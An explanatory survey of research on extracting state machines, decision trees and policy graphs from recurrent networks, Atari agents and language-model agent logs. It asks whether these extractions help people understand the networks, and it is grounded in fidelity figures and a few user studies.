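# Can people understand neural networks through state machines and decision trees?

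## What a state-machine explanation is and what understanding one means

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by passing numbers through layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers inside those layers until the outputs are good enough, but nobody writes down the rule the network ends up following. Recurrent networks are harder to understand because they also carry a memory from one moment to the next, and that memory is a long list of numbers with no stated meaning. To find out what such a network does, some researchers build a much smaller model that behaves like it, such as a diagram of a few states with arrows between them or a branching series of tests. They then study this model in place of the network and usually call it interpretable.

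Calling a diagram of a neural network interpretable implies that people who read it can then do something they could not do before, such as predict what the network will do next or recognize the situation in which it goes wrong. Computer scientists have made such claims since at least the 1990s, often without testing them on readers.

### A robot with three states

A state machine, or finite automaton, has a finite set of states and rules that determine the next state from the current state and the input. It is in exactly one state at a time, and that state is its only record of past inputs.

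Take a small robot that drives across a room. Once a second its sensor reports either "clear" or "blocked". The robot has three states, and each one comes with an action:

| Current state | Action in this state | Next state on "clear" | Next state on "blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | drive forward | A | B |
| B | brake | A | C |
| C | turn | A | C |

Suppose the robot starts in A and the sensor reports blocked, blocked, clear. The first "blocked" moves it from A to B, so it brakes. The second moves it from B to C, so it turns. "Clear" then takes it back to A, and it drives forward. The same reading led to braking at first and to turning a second later, because the robot was in a different state each time.

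This is a Moore machine, which means that each state has an output. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) used such machines to describe networks that play Atari video games. It defines a machine by its states, including a starting state, its possible observations and actions, and two functions. The transition function δ takes a state and an observation and returns the next state, so for the robot δ(A, blocked) = B. The policy π, the rule by which an agent chooses what to do, takes a state and returns an action, so π(B) = brake. Some automata classify sequences instead of choosing actions, and their states output only a yes or a no.

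A decision tree puts the same rule in another shape. It asks one question at a time and ends in an answer:

- Is the input "clear"? If yes, go to A and drive forward.
- If no, is the current state A? If yes, go to B and brake. If no, go to C and turn.

Two questions cover all six entries of the table. The tree also shows that B and C respond to the sensor in the same way, which is easy to miss in the table. But the tree describes only one step. To follow the sequence blocked, blocked, clear, a reader has to go through it three times and remember the current state between passes. A tree that used only the sensor reading could not express the rule, because "blocked" alone does not determine whether the robot brakes or turns.

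Policy graphs look much like state machines, but their arrows show what the agent does and how its surroundings tend to respond, whereas the arrows of the Moore machine show what the robot perceives. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced a version in which each node is a group of situations that the agent treats alike, and each arrow shows an action and the probability that it leads to the next group. For the robot, an arrow marked "forward, 0.9" might run from "open floor" back to "open floor", and another marked "forward, 0.1" from "open floor" to "obstacle ahead" (the numbers are made up). The forecasts are approximate because Topin and Veloso assume that the next group depends only on the current one, and they accept some error as a result. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes the situations with predicates,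 which are short statements that are either true or false, and uses the resulting graph as a stand-in for an agent whose workings nobody can inspect.

The term "policy graph" also has an older meaning, which can confuse readers of the wider literature. *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (2013) uses it for a Moore machine whose nodes are labeled with actions and whose arrows are labeled with observations.

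### Matching the network, reading the machine, using what one has read

If an engineer wrote the robot's table by hand and loaded it into the robot, the table is the robot's rule. But if researchers extracted the table from a recurrent network that drives the robot, the table is a description of that network and could be wrong.

Fidelity is the usual measure of how well an explanation matches the network. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik presented an algorithm that queries a network and grows a decision tree from the answers. They defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples that the tree and the network classify the same way. It ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% across their four data sets. Accuracy, by contrast, measures how often the classifications are correct. On heart-disease records, the tree agreed with the network 94.1% of the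 time but was correct only 81.8% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the network.

A table with high fidelity can still leave out important behavior. Suppose the robot's table and its network choose the same action in 980 of 1,000 recorded seconds, a fidelity of 98%. If the other 20 seconds all come from one corner of the room, where the network makes the robot reverse, then the table doesn't include reversing, and even a careful reader won't learn that the robot does it.

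Perfect fidelity would not make the table readable either. If A, B and C were renamed 17, 4 and 52, and "clear" and "blocked" were replaced with two strings of digits, every transition would be as correct as before. A patient person could still follow the transitions, but would struggle to tell that the system avoids obstacles.

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) extracted a machine with 383 states from a network that plays Pong. Standard minimization, which merges states that never lead to different outputs, reduced it to three. The small machine was logically equivalent to the large one and got the same perfect score. Yet the researchers, two of whom had helped to invent the extraction method, found it "very difficult to understand the strategic role of different states". A single state covered moments of the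 game that look quite different to a human. This is a report of their own experience and not an experiment, but it carries some weight because they had good reason to want the small machine to be readable. It also suggests that a machine with three states is not necessarily easier to understand than one with 383.

People can also read a model without benefiting from it. The clearest evidence comes from outside automata. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear formula. Some saw the formula with its coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment, but its predictions were the same for everyone. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at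 guessing what it would predict, so they could read it. But they were no more likely than the others to follow its advice more closely when doing so would have improved their estimates. In the first experiment, the formula priced two unusual apartments, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, far too high, and people who could see the formula were worse at correcting this than people who saw only its predictions.

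The researchers suspected information overload. In a later experiment they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage almost disappeared. These experiments used house prices and linear formulas, so the result may not hold in the same form for robots and state machines. But it shows that a person can read a model correctly and still miss its error.

Many papers measure the size of explanations instead of testing them on readers. Craven and Shavlik acknowledged that the comprehensibility of a tree is "problematic to measure", so they counted its internal nodes and the symbols in its tests, and argued from those counts that their trees were as comprehensible as ordinary ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) similarly limits the depth of decision trees to make them simulatable, which it defines as a human being reasonably able to inspect the whole model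 at once and calculate its output.

Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a sufficiently deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network, so a model's type alone reveals little about how easy it is to understand. He also notes that "simple enough to step through" can refer to the size of the whole model or to the work needed to reach a single answer. A full tree of depth ten, for instance, has 1,024 endings, but reaching one takes only ten questions. Whether such a tree is readable depends on whether the person needs one answer or a view of the whole.

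Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by how close they come to real use: tests of people doing a real task, tests of people doing a simplified task, and stand-in measures, such as size, that involve no people. They accept stand-in measures mainly where studies with people have already shown that the measure tracks understanding. Using the number of states to evaluate a state machine would therefore require showing that people do better with fewer states. The Pong machine suggests that they will not always do so.

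### What a person might do with the machine

Researchers who do test people have to choose a task, and the choices differ more than the shared word "interpretability" lets on.

In forward prediction, a person gets the explanation and an input and says what the model will do. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the right answer is the model's own output, even when the model is mistaken. For the robot, the question might be what it does if it starts in A and the sensor reports blocked, blocked, clear. The answer, "brake, turn, forward", takes three look-ups in the table, and a person could get it right without knowing what the robot is for.

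Validation asks about everything the machine could ever do. The person gets a requirement and judges whether the described behaviour always meets it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, for example, asked people whether every plan that a set of logical rules allows would win a game of capture the flag. Here are two requirements for the robot:

- *It never drives forward on a "blocked" reading.* This holds. Driving forward happens only in A, and all the arrows into A say "clear".
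- *Once it has braked, it stays put until the path is clear.* This fails. After two "blocked" readings in a row the robot is turning.

A reader can reject the second requirement after finding one sequence that violates it, but has to rule out every such sequence before accepting the first. A reader who tries only a single "blocked" and sees the robot brake will wrongly approve the second requirement. So a person might trace sequences correctly and still be poor at validation, because they have to work out for themselves which sequence to trace.

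Debugging means finding the cause of a symptom, such as the robot circling in a corner with a flat battery. The rule that keeps it in C on "blocked" seems the obvious cause, but a sensor stuck on "blocked" would produce the same circling, and nobody could tell which was at fault from the table alone. Experiments on debugging usually plant a fault or pick out a failure and ask for the cause. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), thirteen graduate students explored simulated drivers that behave normally until some event switches them to a different policy, which in one case was trying to hit other cars. The students had to name the event. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) recruited 70 people online, gave explanations to 37 of them, and asked which features of the surroundings had caused an agent to do something unwanted.

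Debugging draws on knowledge that no state machine contains, mainly knowledge of what the agent should have done. A debugging test is therefore closer to an engineer's real work, but a poor score is harder to attribute to the diagram. Details of a study's design can bias the results of any of these tests.

### Who says that automata are interpretable, and on what evidence

Koul and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their finite machines "lead to improved interpretability". They meant insight they gained themselves, such as seeing that the network for one game made no real use of its memory. The claim is still current. An appendix to *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) is titled "Extracting Interpretable Finite-State Controllers" and aims at compact descriptions that suit both interpretation and mathematical proof. Proof is a separate benefit, since a program can verify a property of a machine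 even when no human could follow the machine.

*Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (Hammerschmidt, Lin and colleagues, 2016) gives the fullest argument that automata should be easy to understand, based on four reasons. First, people can draw an automaton as a graph. Second, its computation is transparent, because every step is of the same kind and a person can check it by eye. Third, it is generative, so people can run it and look at the sequences it produces, or use a model checker, a program that tests whether some property holds. Fourth, automata have a long history in theory and system design, so people already know something about them.

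These reasons support different claims. The drawing and the uniform steps make it plausible that people will do well at forward prediction. The model checker usefully does part of the validation, but this doesn't show whether the person could have done it. Familiarity depends on the reader rather than the automaton, and a software engineer has far more of it than, say, a nurse.

The paper backs the argument with case studies, the most persuasive of which concerns a printer. An earlier project had inferred a state machine for the printer's control software, and by looking at the picture alone, people could find deadlocks (points where the software gets stuck) that were hard to see in the raw data. This inspection helped uncover bugs that the developers did not know about. But recognizing the deadlocks took knowledge of how the controller works, and the paper does not report how many readers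 would find them. Hammerschmidt and colleagues did not test their four reasons on people. They say that interpretability is not built into the models and depends on what the user needs, which is more cautious than much of what others have written.

Shvo, Li and colleagues (2020) go further in *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization*, writing that "many people will find the DFA structure highly interpretable". A DFA, or deterministic finite automaton, is an ordinary state machine in which each input leads to exactly one next state. Theirs classify sequences of events, for example by identifying which family of malware produced a series of system calls. In an appendix, they walk through a ten-state malware detector and remark that following a sequence through it "can be done by anyone".

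They did not test this on people either. They carefully measured classification accuracy on six data sets, mostly over 30 runs each. On records from an educational game, their automata recognized the player's goal 78% of the time, compared with 87% for a recurrent network. They report no such figure for interpretability. They leave it to usability studies to determine which form of explanation works best, and defer a detailed look at how effective the explanations are to "a separate paper". They also concede in the appendix that their example automata require familiarity with the subject and suit domain experts best. This is slightly at odds with "anyone", unless the word means only that anyone can follow the arrows. In that sense the remark is probably true, but it is only a claim about forward prediction.

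In both papers, the automata come from recorded data, not from a trained network. Each automaton is itself the model, so there is no network for it to match. The open questions are whether people can read it and whether reading it helps them.

The lack of tests extends beyond these two papers. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that call specifications in temporal logic interpretable, and none had tested that claim on human readers. Temporal logic is a notation for rules about what must happen and when, and it is closely related to automata.

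A person may not be able to understand an automaton from its diagram alone. In *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) observe that automata "can be very complex and difficult to make sense of directly". They therefore explain one decision at a time by finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the result. When the robot drives forward after blocked, blocked, clear, the final "clear" is enough to explain the decision, because "clear" leads to A from every state. When it turns after clear, blocked, blocked, the explanation needs both "blocked" readings. A person can understand either explanation without seeing the table.

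## How a neural network is turned into a small machine and what that hides

A recurrent network's memory is a list of numbers, 32 of them in the Atari networks discussed below. Each number can take any value within a range, so the network has no ready-made set of states to copy into a table. To extract a state machine, researchers have to decide which memories count as the same state, and often which observations count as the same observation. They then usually shrink the resulting machine. Both steps discard information, including some that a reader would want.

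### From memory to a table of states

Koul and colleagues call their method quantized bottleneck insertion. It starts from a finished network that plays a game. At each step the network reduces the screen to a list of features, combines these with its previous memory to get a new memory, and computes an action from that. Koul and colleagues suspected that such a memory, although continuous, often stands for a few discrete facts. They try to expose them in six steps:

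1. They let the network play and save its features and its memory at every step. For the Atari games they replaced some of its moves with random ones, so that the recordings would cover more situations.
2. They train two autoencoders, one on the features and one on the memories. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. Here every unit in the middle layer has to output −1, 0 or +1, so the layer turns a list of continuous numbers into a code such as (+1, 0, −1, −1). In symbols, b(x) = D(quantize(E(x))), where E is the encoder, D is the decoder and "quantize" rounds each number to one of the three values.
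3. They splice the autoencoders into the network, at the points where features and memory pass from one part to the next. With perfect rebuilding, the network would behave exactly as before.
4. Rebuilding is never quite perfect, so if performance drops they train the spliced network to reproduce the probabilities that the original gave to each action. Training it to copy only the chosen action turned out to be less stable.
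5. They run the spliced network and list every memory code that turns up as a state and every feature code as an observation. The transitions that occur go into a table.
6. They minimize the table, merging equivalent states and also observations that always have the same effect.

A memory code of 64 units has about 3.4 × 10³⁰ possible values. In Pong, only 373 of them turned up.

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on problems with known answers. In three artificial environments, the best policy needed only the current observation, only a count of the steps so far, or both. They ran twelve extractions with codes of different lengths, and eleven gave exactly the smallest correct machine. The twelfth was right 98% of the time but had 50 states where 10 would have been enough. They also tested a network that checks whether a string contains an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s.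 With a 16-unit code they recovered the known four-state machine, but with an 8-unit code they got 115 states and 96% accuracy. So a large machine doesn't necessarily mean that the network does something complicated, because a slightly faulty code can also add states.

For the Atari games nobody knew the right answer in advance. With 64 units for the memory and 400 for the observations, the results were:

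| Game | States before minimizing | States after | Observations after | Network's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 373 | 3 | 10 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 49 | 33 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 2,621 | 14 | 119 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 1,888 | 8 | 30 | 773 | 415 |
| Space Invaders | 1,625 | 12 | 29 | 1,820 | 1,235 |

The machine lost points in Breakout because it gets stuck after clearing the first board, when the player must press the fire button to continue. This moment is rare and the autoencoders reconstructed it badly, so the machine never presses the button and the game times out. A person who studied the eight-state machine would learn nothing about how the network plays the second board.

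Koul and colleagues based their conclusions about interpretability on the pattern of the arrows. In the Pong machine, each observation leads to the same state whatever the previous state was, so they concluded that the policy needs no memory. The Bowling machine has only one observation, so its actions depend only on how much time has passed. It plays a fixed opening and then repeats a loop, which they remark is not obvious from watching the game. In Freeway, the policy always moves up.

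These insights are real and may well justify the effort. But Koul and colleagues reached them without knowing what any single state or observation stood for. They say they had not yet tried to work this out for any Atari game, and they expected it to be hard for moderately complex policies. Their claim of improved interpretability therefore rests on the simplest machines, and they ran no user study.

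### Other routes from network to automaton

Researchers have extracted automata from recurrent networks since the 1990s. The oldest approach is clustering. A researcher runs the network, collects its memories and sorts them into groups with an algorithm such as k-means. Each group becomes a state. Some policy graphs rely on a similar grouping. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) point out in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* that the researcher has to choose the number of groups in advance and that nothing guarantees the automaton will match the network.

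Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted a classic learning algorithm that queries the network instead. The algorithm can ask whether the network accepts a particular sequence, or propose a complete machine and ask whether it is equivalent to the network. If it isn't, the algorithm receives a sequence on which the two disagree and uses it to build a better machine. Checking a whole machine can take a great deal of computation, because there are infinitely many sequences to compare.

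Merrill and Tsilivis avoid these computationally demanding questions. They begin with a tree that has a separate state for every beginning of every sample sequence. Then they merge two states if the network gives the same output at both and its memory is nearly the same at both. Unlike minimization, this merging changes what the machine does on new sequences, because it adds loops to a tree that only covered the samples. They minimize the machine afterwards, which leaves its outputs unchanged. The resulting machines matched the networks on seven standard test languages.

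*State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, 2022) changes the network itself by tying its memory, during training, to a fixed number of learned points that later serve as the machine's states. On the easiest of the standard languages, the network had ten points available and used only as many as the task required. Training this way makes a mismatch between the machine and the network less likely, but it doesn't help someone understand a network that already exists.

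Large vocabularies make an extracted automaton hard to read, even if the extraction goes well. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with a news data set of 20,317 different words and estimated that about half of them occur no more than twice. Most combinations of state and word therefore never appear in the data, so the researchers had to estimate the missing transitions from those of similar states. They describe rules extracted at this scale as "difficult to grasp and interpret". To explain a decision, they turn each word's transitions into a list of numbers and use the lists to work out which words influenced the result, so nobody has to read the automaton itself.

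### What minimization merges

Suppose the robot from the previous section had two braking states, one that it enters in front of a wall and one that it enters in front of a child. It brakes in both states, then drives on after "clear" and turns after "blocked". No sequence of sensor readings could produce different actions from the two states, so minimization merges them. The robot behaves as before, but the merged "brake" state covers two situations a person would want to keep apart, and no short label fits it.

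Danesh and colleagues found this in the Atari machines. In their minimized machine for Ms. Pac-Man, for example, they picked out four screens that it can encounter in a single state. One comes from early in the game, when the maze is full of rewards. Two come from the middle of the game, one with no threat nearby and one with a ghost very close. The last comes from near the end, when few rewards remain. The minimization algorithm compares only outputs and transitions and has no information about ghosts or rewards.

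Gaps in the table probably make the problem worse. The recorded games visit only some combinations of state and observation, and the rest stay blank. The 1959 minimization procedure lets two states merge as long as no recorded entries conflict. In the full Pong machine of Danesh and colleagues, there are 383 states and 369 different observations, and nearly every observation belongs to a single moment of play. Two states therefore rarely have an entry for the same observation, and little prevents states with the same action from merging. This would explain why three states remain in a game where the network has three actions.

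It would also explain why the full and minimized machines differ in whether their moves depend on the screen. In the full 383-state machine, every state has exactly one successor, so the sequence of moves never depends on the screen. In the minimized machine, the next state depends on the screen in all three states. Someone reading the full machine would conclude that the network plays from memory and ignores the screen, while someone reading the minimized one would probably conclude, as Koul and colleagues did about their own Pong machine, that it reacts to the screen and needs no memory. Both machines can play perfectly because the game runs identically every time. The current screen and the number of steps so far therefore carry almost the same information, and a policy could rely on either. The diagrams alone can't show which one the network uses.

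Merging can also reduce performance when the environment varies. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, one full machine scored 205 and its minimized version scored 147. Some of that gap could be chance, but we would expect such a gap if merging had filled in some of the blanks wrongly.

### Keeping the decision points

Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the full machine and simplify only the drawing. They replace a run of states that each have one successor with a single arrow, labeled with the length of the run. If the machine goes around a loop a fixed number of times, they unroll the loop first, because drawing it as a loop would wrongly suggest a choice. They merge several arrows between the same two states into one arrow with a count. They can also collapse the stretches at the start and end of a game in which actions have no effect, but a person has to mark where these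 stretches begin and end.

None of this changes what the machine does. The states that remain are decision points, from which the next state depends on the observation. The researchers analyzed seven Atari games and three standard control tasks. The table gives their results for the smaller of the two code sizes that they tried, and its last column refers to a further step that the next part explains:

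| Task | States in full machine | Decision points in full machine | States after minimizing | Decision points after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Pong | 383 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Bowling | 608 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Breakout | 2,479 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 21 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 2,167 | 46 | 16 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 30 | 0 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
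| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 41 | 184 |

Boxing shows that a machine with fewer states can be harder to understand. The full machine has 1,274 states but no decision point, so it is a long list of moves whose structure is easy to see. Minimization cuts it to 19 states, but the next state depends on the screen in every one of them. Danesh and colleagues call that diagram tangled and very hard to decode.

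Their approach isn't better on every measure, though. The full Space Invaders machine has 102 decision points, while the minimized one has only 30 states in total, so the minimized machine is better if judged by size alone. The argument for the larger machine is that each of its decision points belongs to a recognizable moment in the game. That is a claim about meaning, which can't be confirmed by counting. The next section covers experiments on how the number of states affects readers.

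### Finding out whether a decision matters

Danesh and colleagues built a tool that they call differential attention to find out what the machine is reacting to at a decision point. It takes two screens that send the machine down different branches and looks for the pixels responsible.

The two screens have different codes, so at least one unit differs between them. For each such unit, the tool takes the difference between the two values just before rounding and divides it among the pixels. If f is the unit's value before rounding and o₁ and o₂ are the two screens, the pixel scores add up to f(o₁) − f(o₂). If the two values were 0.8 and −0.6, the scores would add up to 1.4, and a pixel with a score of 0.7 would account for half of the difference. The tool then averages the sizes of each pixel's scores over all the units that differ and draws the result as a heat map.

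The Pong machine that the researchers examined most closely, which used the larger code size, had one decision point left after the reductions. The machine reaches it once per round and then enters one of three loops. The two screens the researchers compared looked almost identical. The heat map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, where a person would expect a Pong player to look, but the machine was branching on a very slight difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds.

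Danesh and colleagues doubted that this had any value for the game, so they tested it with what they call functional pruning. They remove the least-used branch at a decision point and send the machine down the most-used branch whenever it would have taken the removed one. If the machine then plays without its score falling by more than a set tolerance, the branch stays out. Otherwise, they put it back and try another. Unlike the earlier reductions, functional pruning can change what the machine does.

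In Pong, the researchers could remove every branch but one without losing a point. The same happened in all seven Atari games and with both code sizes. Each machine was left with no decision points, only a fixed sequence of moves that a player could make without seeing the screen. One Ms. Pac-Man machine scored 20 points more after pruning. The researchers repeated the analysis on networks from another training algorithm and again found no decision points after pruning.

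They compare these policies to a driver who has two equally good routes to a shop and chooses between them by whether the temperature is an odd or even number. The driver does look at the thermometer, but it would be wrong to conclude that temperature matters for getting to the shop.

This is a problem for how people commonly read attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. If the map highlights the ball, people naturally infer that the network is tracking the ball in order to hit it. In Ms. Pac-Man, the map correctly showed that the choice depended on whether Pac-Man was in a certain place and, more faintly, whether a ghost was. A person would probably interpret this as pursuit and escape, but that explanation was wrong, because the machine played just as well once it could no longer respond to either position.

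The result is limited because these versions of the games are deterministic. The same moves always lead to the same screens, so some fixed sequence of moves was bound to work. Danesh and colleagues reasonably reply that a network wouldn't necessarily learn one, and that most of their full machines did respond to the screen. But pruning shows only that the policies could ignore their observations in an unchanging game. A policy that ignored the screen would presumably do badly if the ball started somewhere new.

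The control tasks, which do involve chance, gave different results. The pruned machine for CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, had two decision points, and both made sense. It pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold and then pushes right. The machine for Lunar Lander kept 184 of its 195 decision points after pruning, and the researchers found it difficult to describe concisely. When they tried Atari games with randomness, different games produced largely separate sets of states. The researchers aren't sure whether their method is at fault or whether the networks really do store many fixed routines and pick whichever fits best.

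### What the experts' own difficulty can show

Danesh and colleagues also had trouble understanding minimized machines for tasks other than Pong. The clearest example is Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-link arm. The minimized machine has three states and eleven observations, and after various attempts they could not clearly describe how it worked. The pruned machine has four states and three observations, which let them explain the policy in a few sentences. The policy applies torque one way until the lower link can rise no further, then the other way as gravity pulls the link back, and repeats this until the arm has enough momentum.

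This testimony comes from experts, so it is stronger evidence of failure than of success. The researchers knew the tasks, the networks and the extraction method. If they couldn't say what a three-state machine was doing, a newcomer probably couldn't either. But their success with the pruned machine doesn't show that anyone else would succeed. Danesh and colleagues don't claim that it does, since they intend their method for reinforcement learning researchers and advanced practitioners.

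Their testimony also doesn't establish that structure alone made the pruned Acrobot machine easier to understand, because that machine also had better labels, in the form of plots linking its decisions to joint angles and speeds. Two of them may have had a stake in the older approach, but all four were now presenting a replacement for it, which gave them a reason to find fault with minimized machines. Finally, they were trying to understand strategy, and someone who only had to say which action follows a given sequence of codes might find the three-state machine easy.

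An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by giving different people the full, minimized and pruned machines, with and without labels, and asking them all the same questions. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind, nor any user test of a machine extracted from a recurrent network.

### Machines for a program to check

Much of the recent work on extraction produces state machines for software to analyze rather than for people to read. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents Lexpop, a system for planning problems in which the agent sees only part of the situation but the researchers have a complete mathematical model of it. Lexpop trains a recurrent network on simulations, extracts a small state machine that imitates it, and passes the machine to Storm, a model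 checker. Storm calculates exactly how well the machine will do, for example its probability of reaching a goal. The network's own performance can only be estimated from sample runs.

Hudák and colleagues revise Koul and colleagues' approach to extraction. They object that the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of three-valued units in the code, that such a code cannot represent random changes of memory, and that the usual way of training through the rounding step is biased. Their version has one unit per state, so the user sets the maximum number of states in advance.

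Three states were enough for all seven standard test problems, usually with little loss of performance. In one problem with 314,000 possible situations, the network reached its goal with a probability of about 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the three-state machine and 0.58 for a leading conventional planner. On some harder problems, where a single machine has to work in thousands of variants of an environment, the extracted machines performed clearly worse than their networks. In one such case, the gap disappeared when the researchers repeated the extraction without forcing the memory into discrete states, which showed that the limit on memory had caused it.

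Hudák and colleagues call their extraction network "self-interpretable", but the machine it produces can be too large for a person to read. In the problem with 314,000 situations, the agent can make about 158,000 different observations. The machine's action depends on both its state and the observation, so a machine with three states still needs a table of roughly 474,000 entries. The small number of states speeds up model checking, which in the worst case took six times as long with machines from an older extraction method.

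In return, Lexpop makes it largely unnecessary to check whether the machine matches the network, because the user can run the verified machine instead. The guarantee then applies to the controller actually in use. It covers only the specified properties, and it holds only as far as the mathematical model is accurate.

### Machines from language models and their agents

Researchers have also extracted state machines from transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes work from the previous year that treated transformers as black boxes, approximated their behavior with automata that have continuous states, and then converted these into ordinary finite automata. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) instead clusters a language model's internal activity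 while it reasons, and uses a second language model to give each cluster a name and a one-sentence description. The main evidence for interpretability is the researchers' own comparison of the resulting diagrams. They also report a score for which one language model describes the course of the reasoning from the written answer and another describes it from the sequence of clusters alone. This score measures how well the clusters recover what is visible in the text, and involves no human readers.

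Other researchers build machines from logs of what language-model agents do, without looking inside the model. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that tries to break into deliberately vulnerable computers. They recorded 20 runs on each of twelve computers, had a language model sort the commands and responses into categories, and learned state machines with probabilities on their arrows. One state machine showed that after discovering an exploitable permission, the agent used it at once in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring, a pattern that a single log would not have revealed.

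To make two machines easier to understand, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues cut one from 57 states to 7 and the other from 41 to 7. They kept only the paths that lead to success or only the most likely arrows, and merged groups of states that lead back to one another. Like minimization, this can hide important steps. In the 41-state machine, reading a certain file was important for breaking in, but part of that step was merged into a block of exploratory activity. The researchers plan user studies to test whether people understand the machines and can use them to spot failures.

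Machines built from logs can also reveal less about the model than they seem to. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built machines of 7 to 43 states from twelve public collections of agent logs. They treat two moments as the same state if the agent has just done the same type of activity, so the number of states is always the number of activity types plus one, and it depends on how finely the researchers divided the activities. On customer-service tasks, a single machine fit every run of four different language models. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that the tools and the task shape the machine more than the model does. The layout of such a machine is close to useless for telling these models apart, although the probabilities on its arrows may still help.

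*Taxi* (2026) draws such diagrams for four agents that examine code for security flaws, and the diagrams do differ. Gemini 3 Pro tends to alternate between locating code and reading code other than the part in question, while Claude and DeepSeek often consult a tool for vulnerability patterns just before they conclude. But even someone who read the diagram perfectly would often guess the next step wrong. With 29 types of behavior, knowing the current one reduces the uncertainty about the next from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits, which is like going from 18 equally likely options to 10.

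Cho and colleagues did test a reader, although it was a language model. They asked GPT-4.1 mini to predict an agent's next step in a retail customer-service task. Given only the log so far, it was right 27.6% of the time. With the current state, its transitions and the full graph, it was right 52.2% of the time. It did best, at 65.1%, with just the probabilities of the next steps and 15 likely continuations from the current state. The researchers explain that listing every state and transition obscured the relevant part. People might have the same trouble with a full diagram, but they can skip most of a picture in a way that a model reading a text list cannot.

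## How size and structure affect the difficulty of reading

Researchers who minimize a machine, prune a tree or cap its depth usually assume that smaller machines and trees are easier to read. Danesh and colleagues had trouble with three-state machines, which counts against this assumption, but they were only four experts. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have tested parts of the assumption on larger groups, mostly with machines and rules they wrote by hand.

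### Working out a hidden machine

Kendall and Oprea (2024), in *On the complexity of forming mental models*, gave 99 people eight puzzles each online. In each puzzle, a person saw twelve inputs, each a or b, and the output that followed each one, x or y. A hidden state machine with two or three states produced the outputs. The person then received twelve more inputs and predicted the output after each one, without finding out whether the predictions were right. Finally, the person described the rule in words. People earned 35 cents for each correct prediction. They also had a chance to earn 35 cents for each correct prediction that a graduate student later made from their description alone.

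Kendall and Oprea counted a puzzle as solved if at least 11 of the 12 predictions were right, which someone guessing at random would do about three times in a thousand. People solved 41% of the puzzles. The table combines these results with the properties that Kendall and Oprea list for each machine in a supplement. "Patterns" and "items" are two measures of complexity, explained below the table.

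| Machine | What it does | States | Transitions | Patterns | Items | Solved | Described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | alternates between x and y, whatever the input | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 76% | 69% |
| A3 | repeats a cycle of three outputs, whatever the input | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 73% | 56% |
| I2 | gives one output after a, the other after b | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 64% | 56% |
| H2 | one letter fixes the output, the other flips it | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 35% | 20% |
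| H3 | a three-state extension of H2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 29% | 8% |
| S2 | one letter flips the output, the other leaves it alone | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 22% | 19% |
| I3 | one letter always gives x, the other gives y only when it comes twice in a row | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 22% | 15% |
| S3 | one letter advances a cycle of three outputs, the other leaves the output alone | 3 | 6 | no limit | no limit | 5% | 2% |

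People solved more of the two-state puzzles (49%) than the three-state ones (32%). But solve rates varied much more between machines of the same size, by 54 percentage points among the two-state machines and 68 among the three-state ones. People found A3, which has three states, easier than three of the four two-state machines.

I2 and S2 show what the number of states leaves out. They have the same number of states and the same number of transitions:

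| Current output | I2, next output on a | I2, next output on b | S2, next output on a | S2, next output on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | x | y | x |
| y | y | x | x | y |

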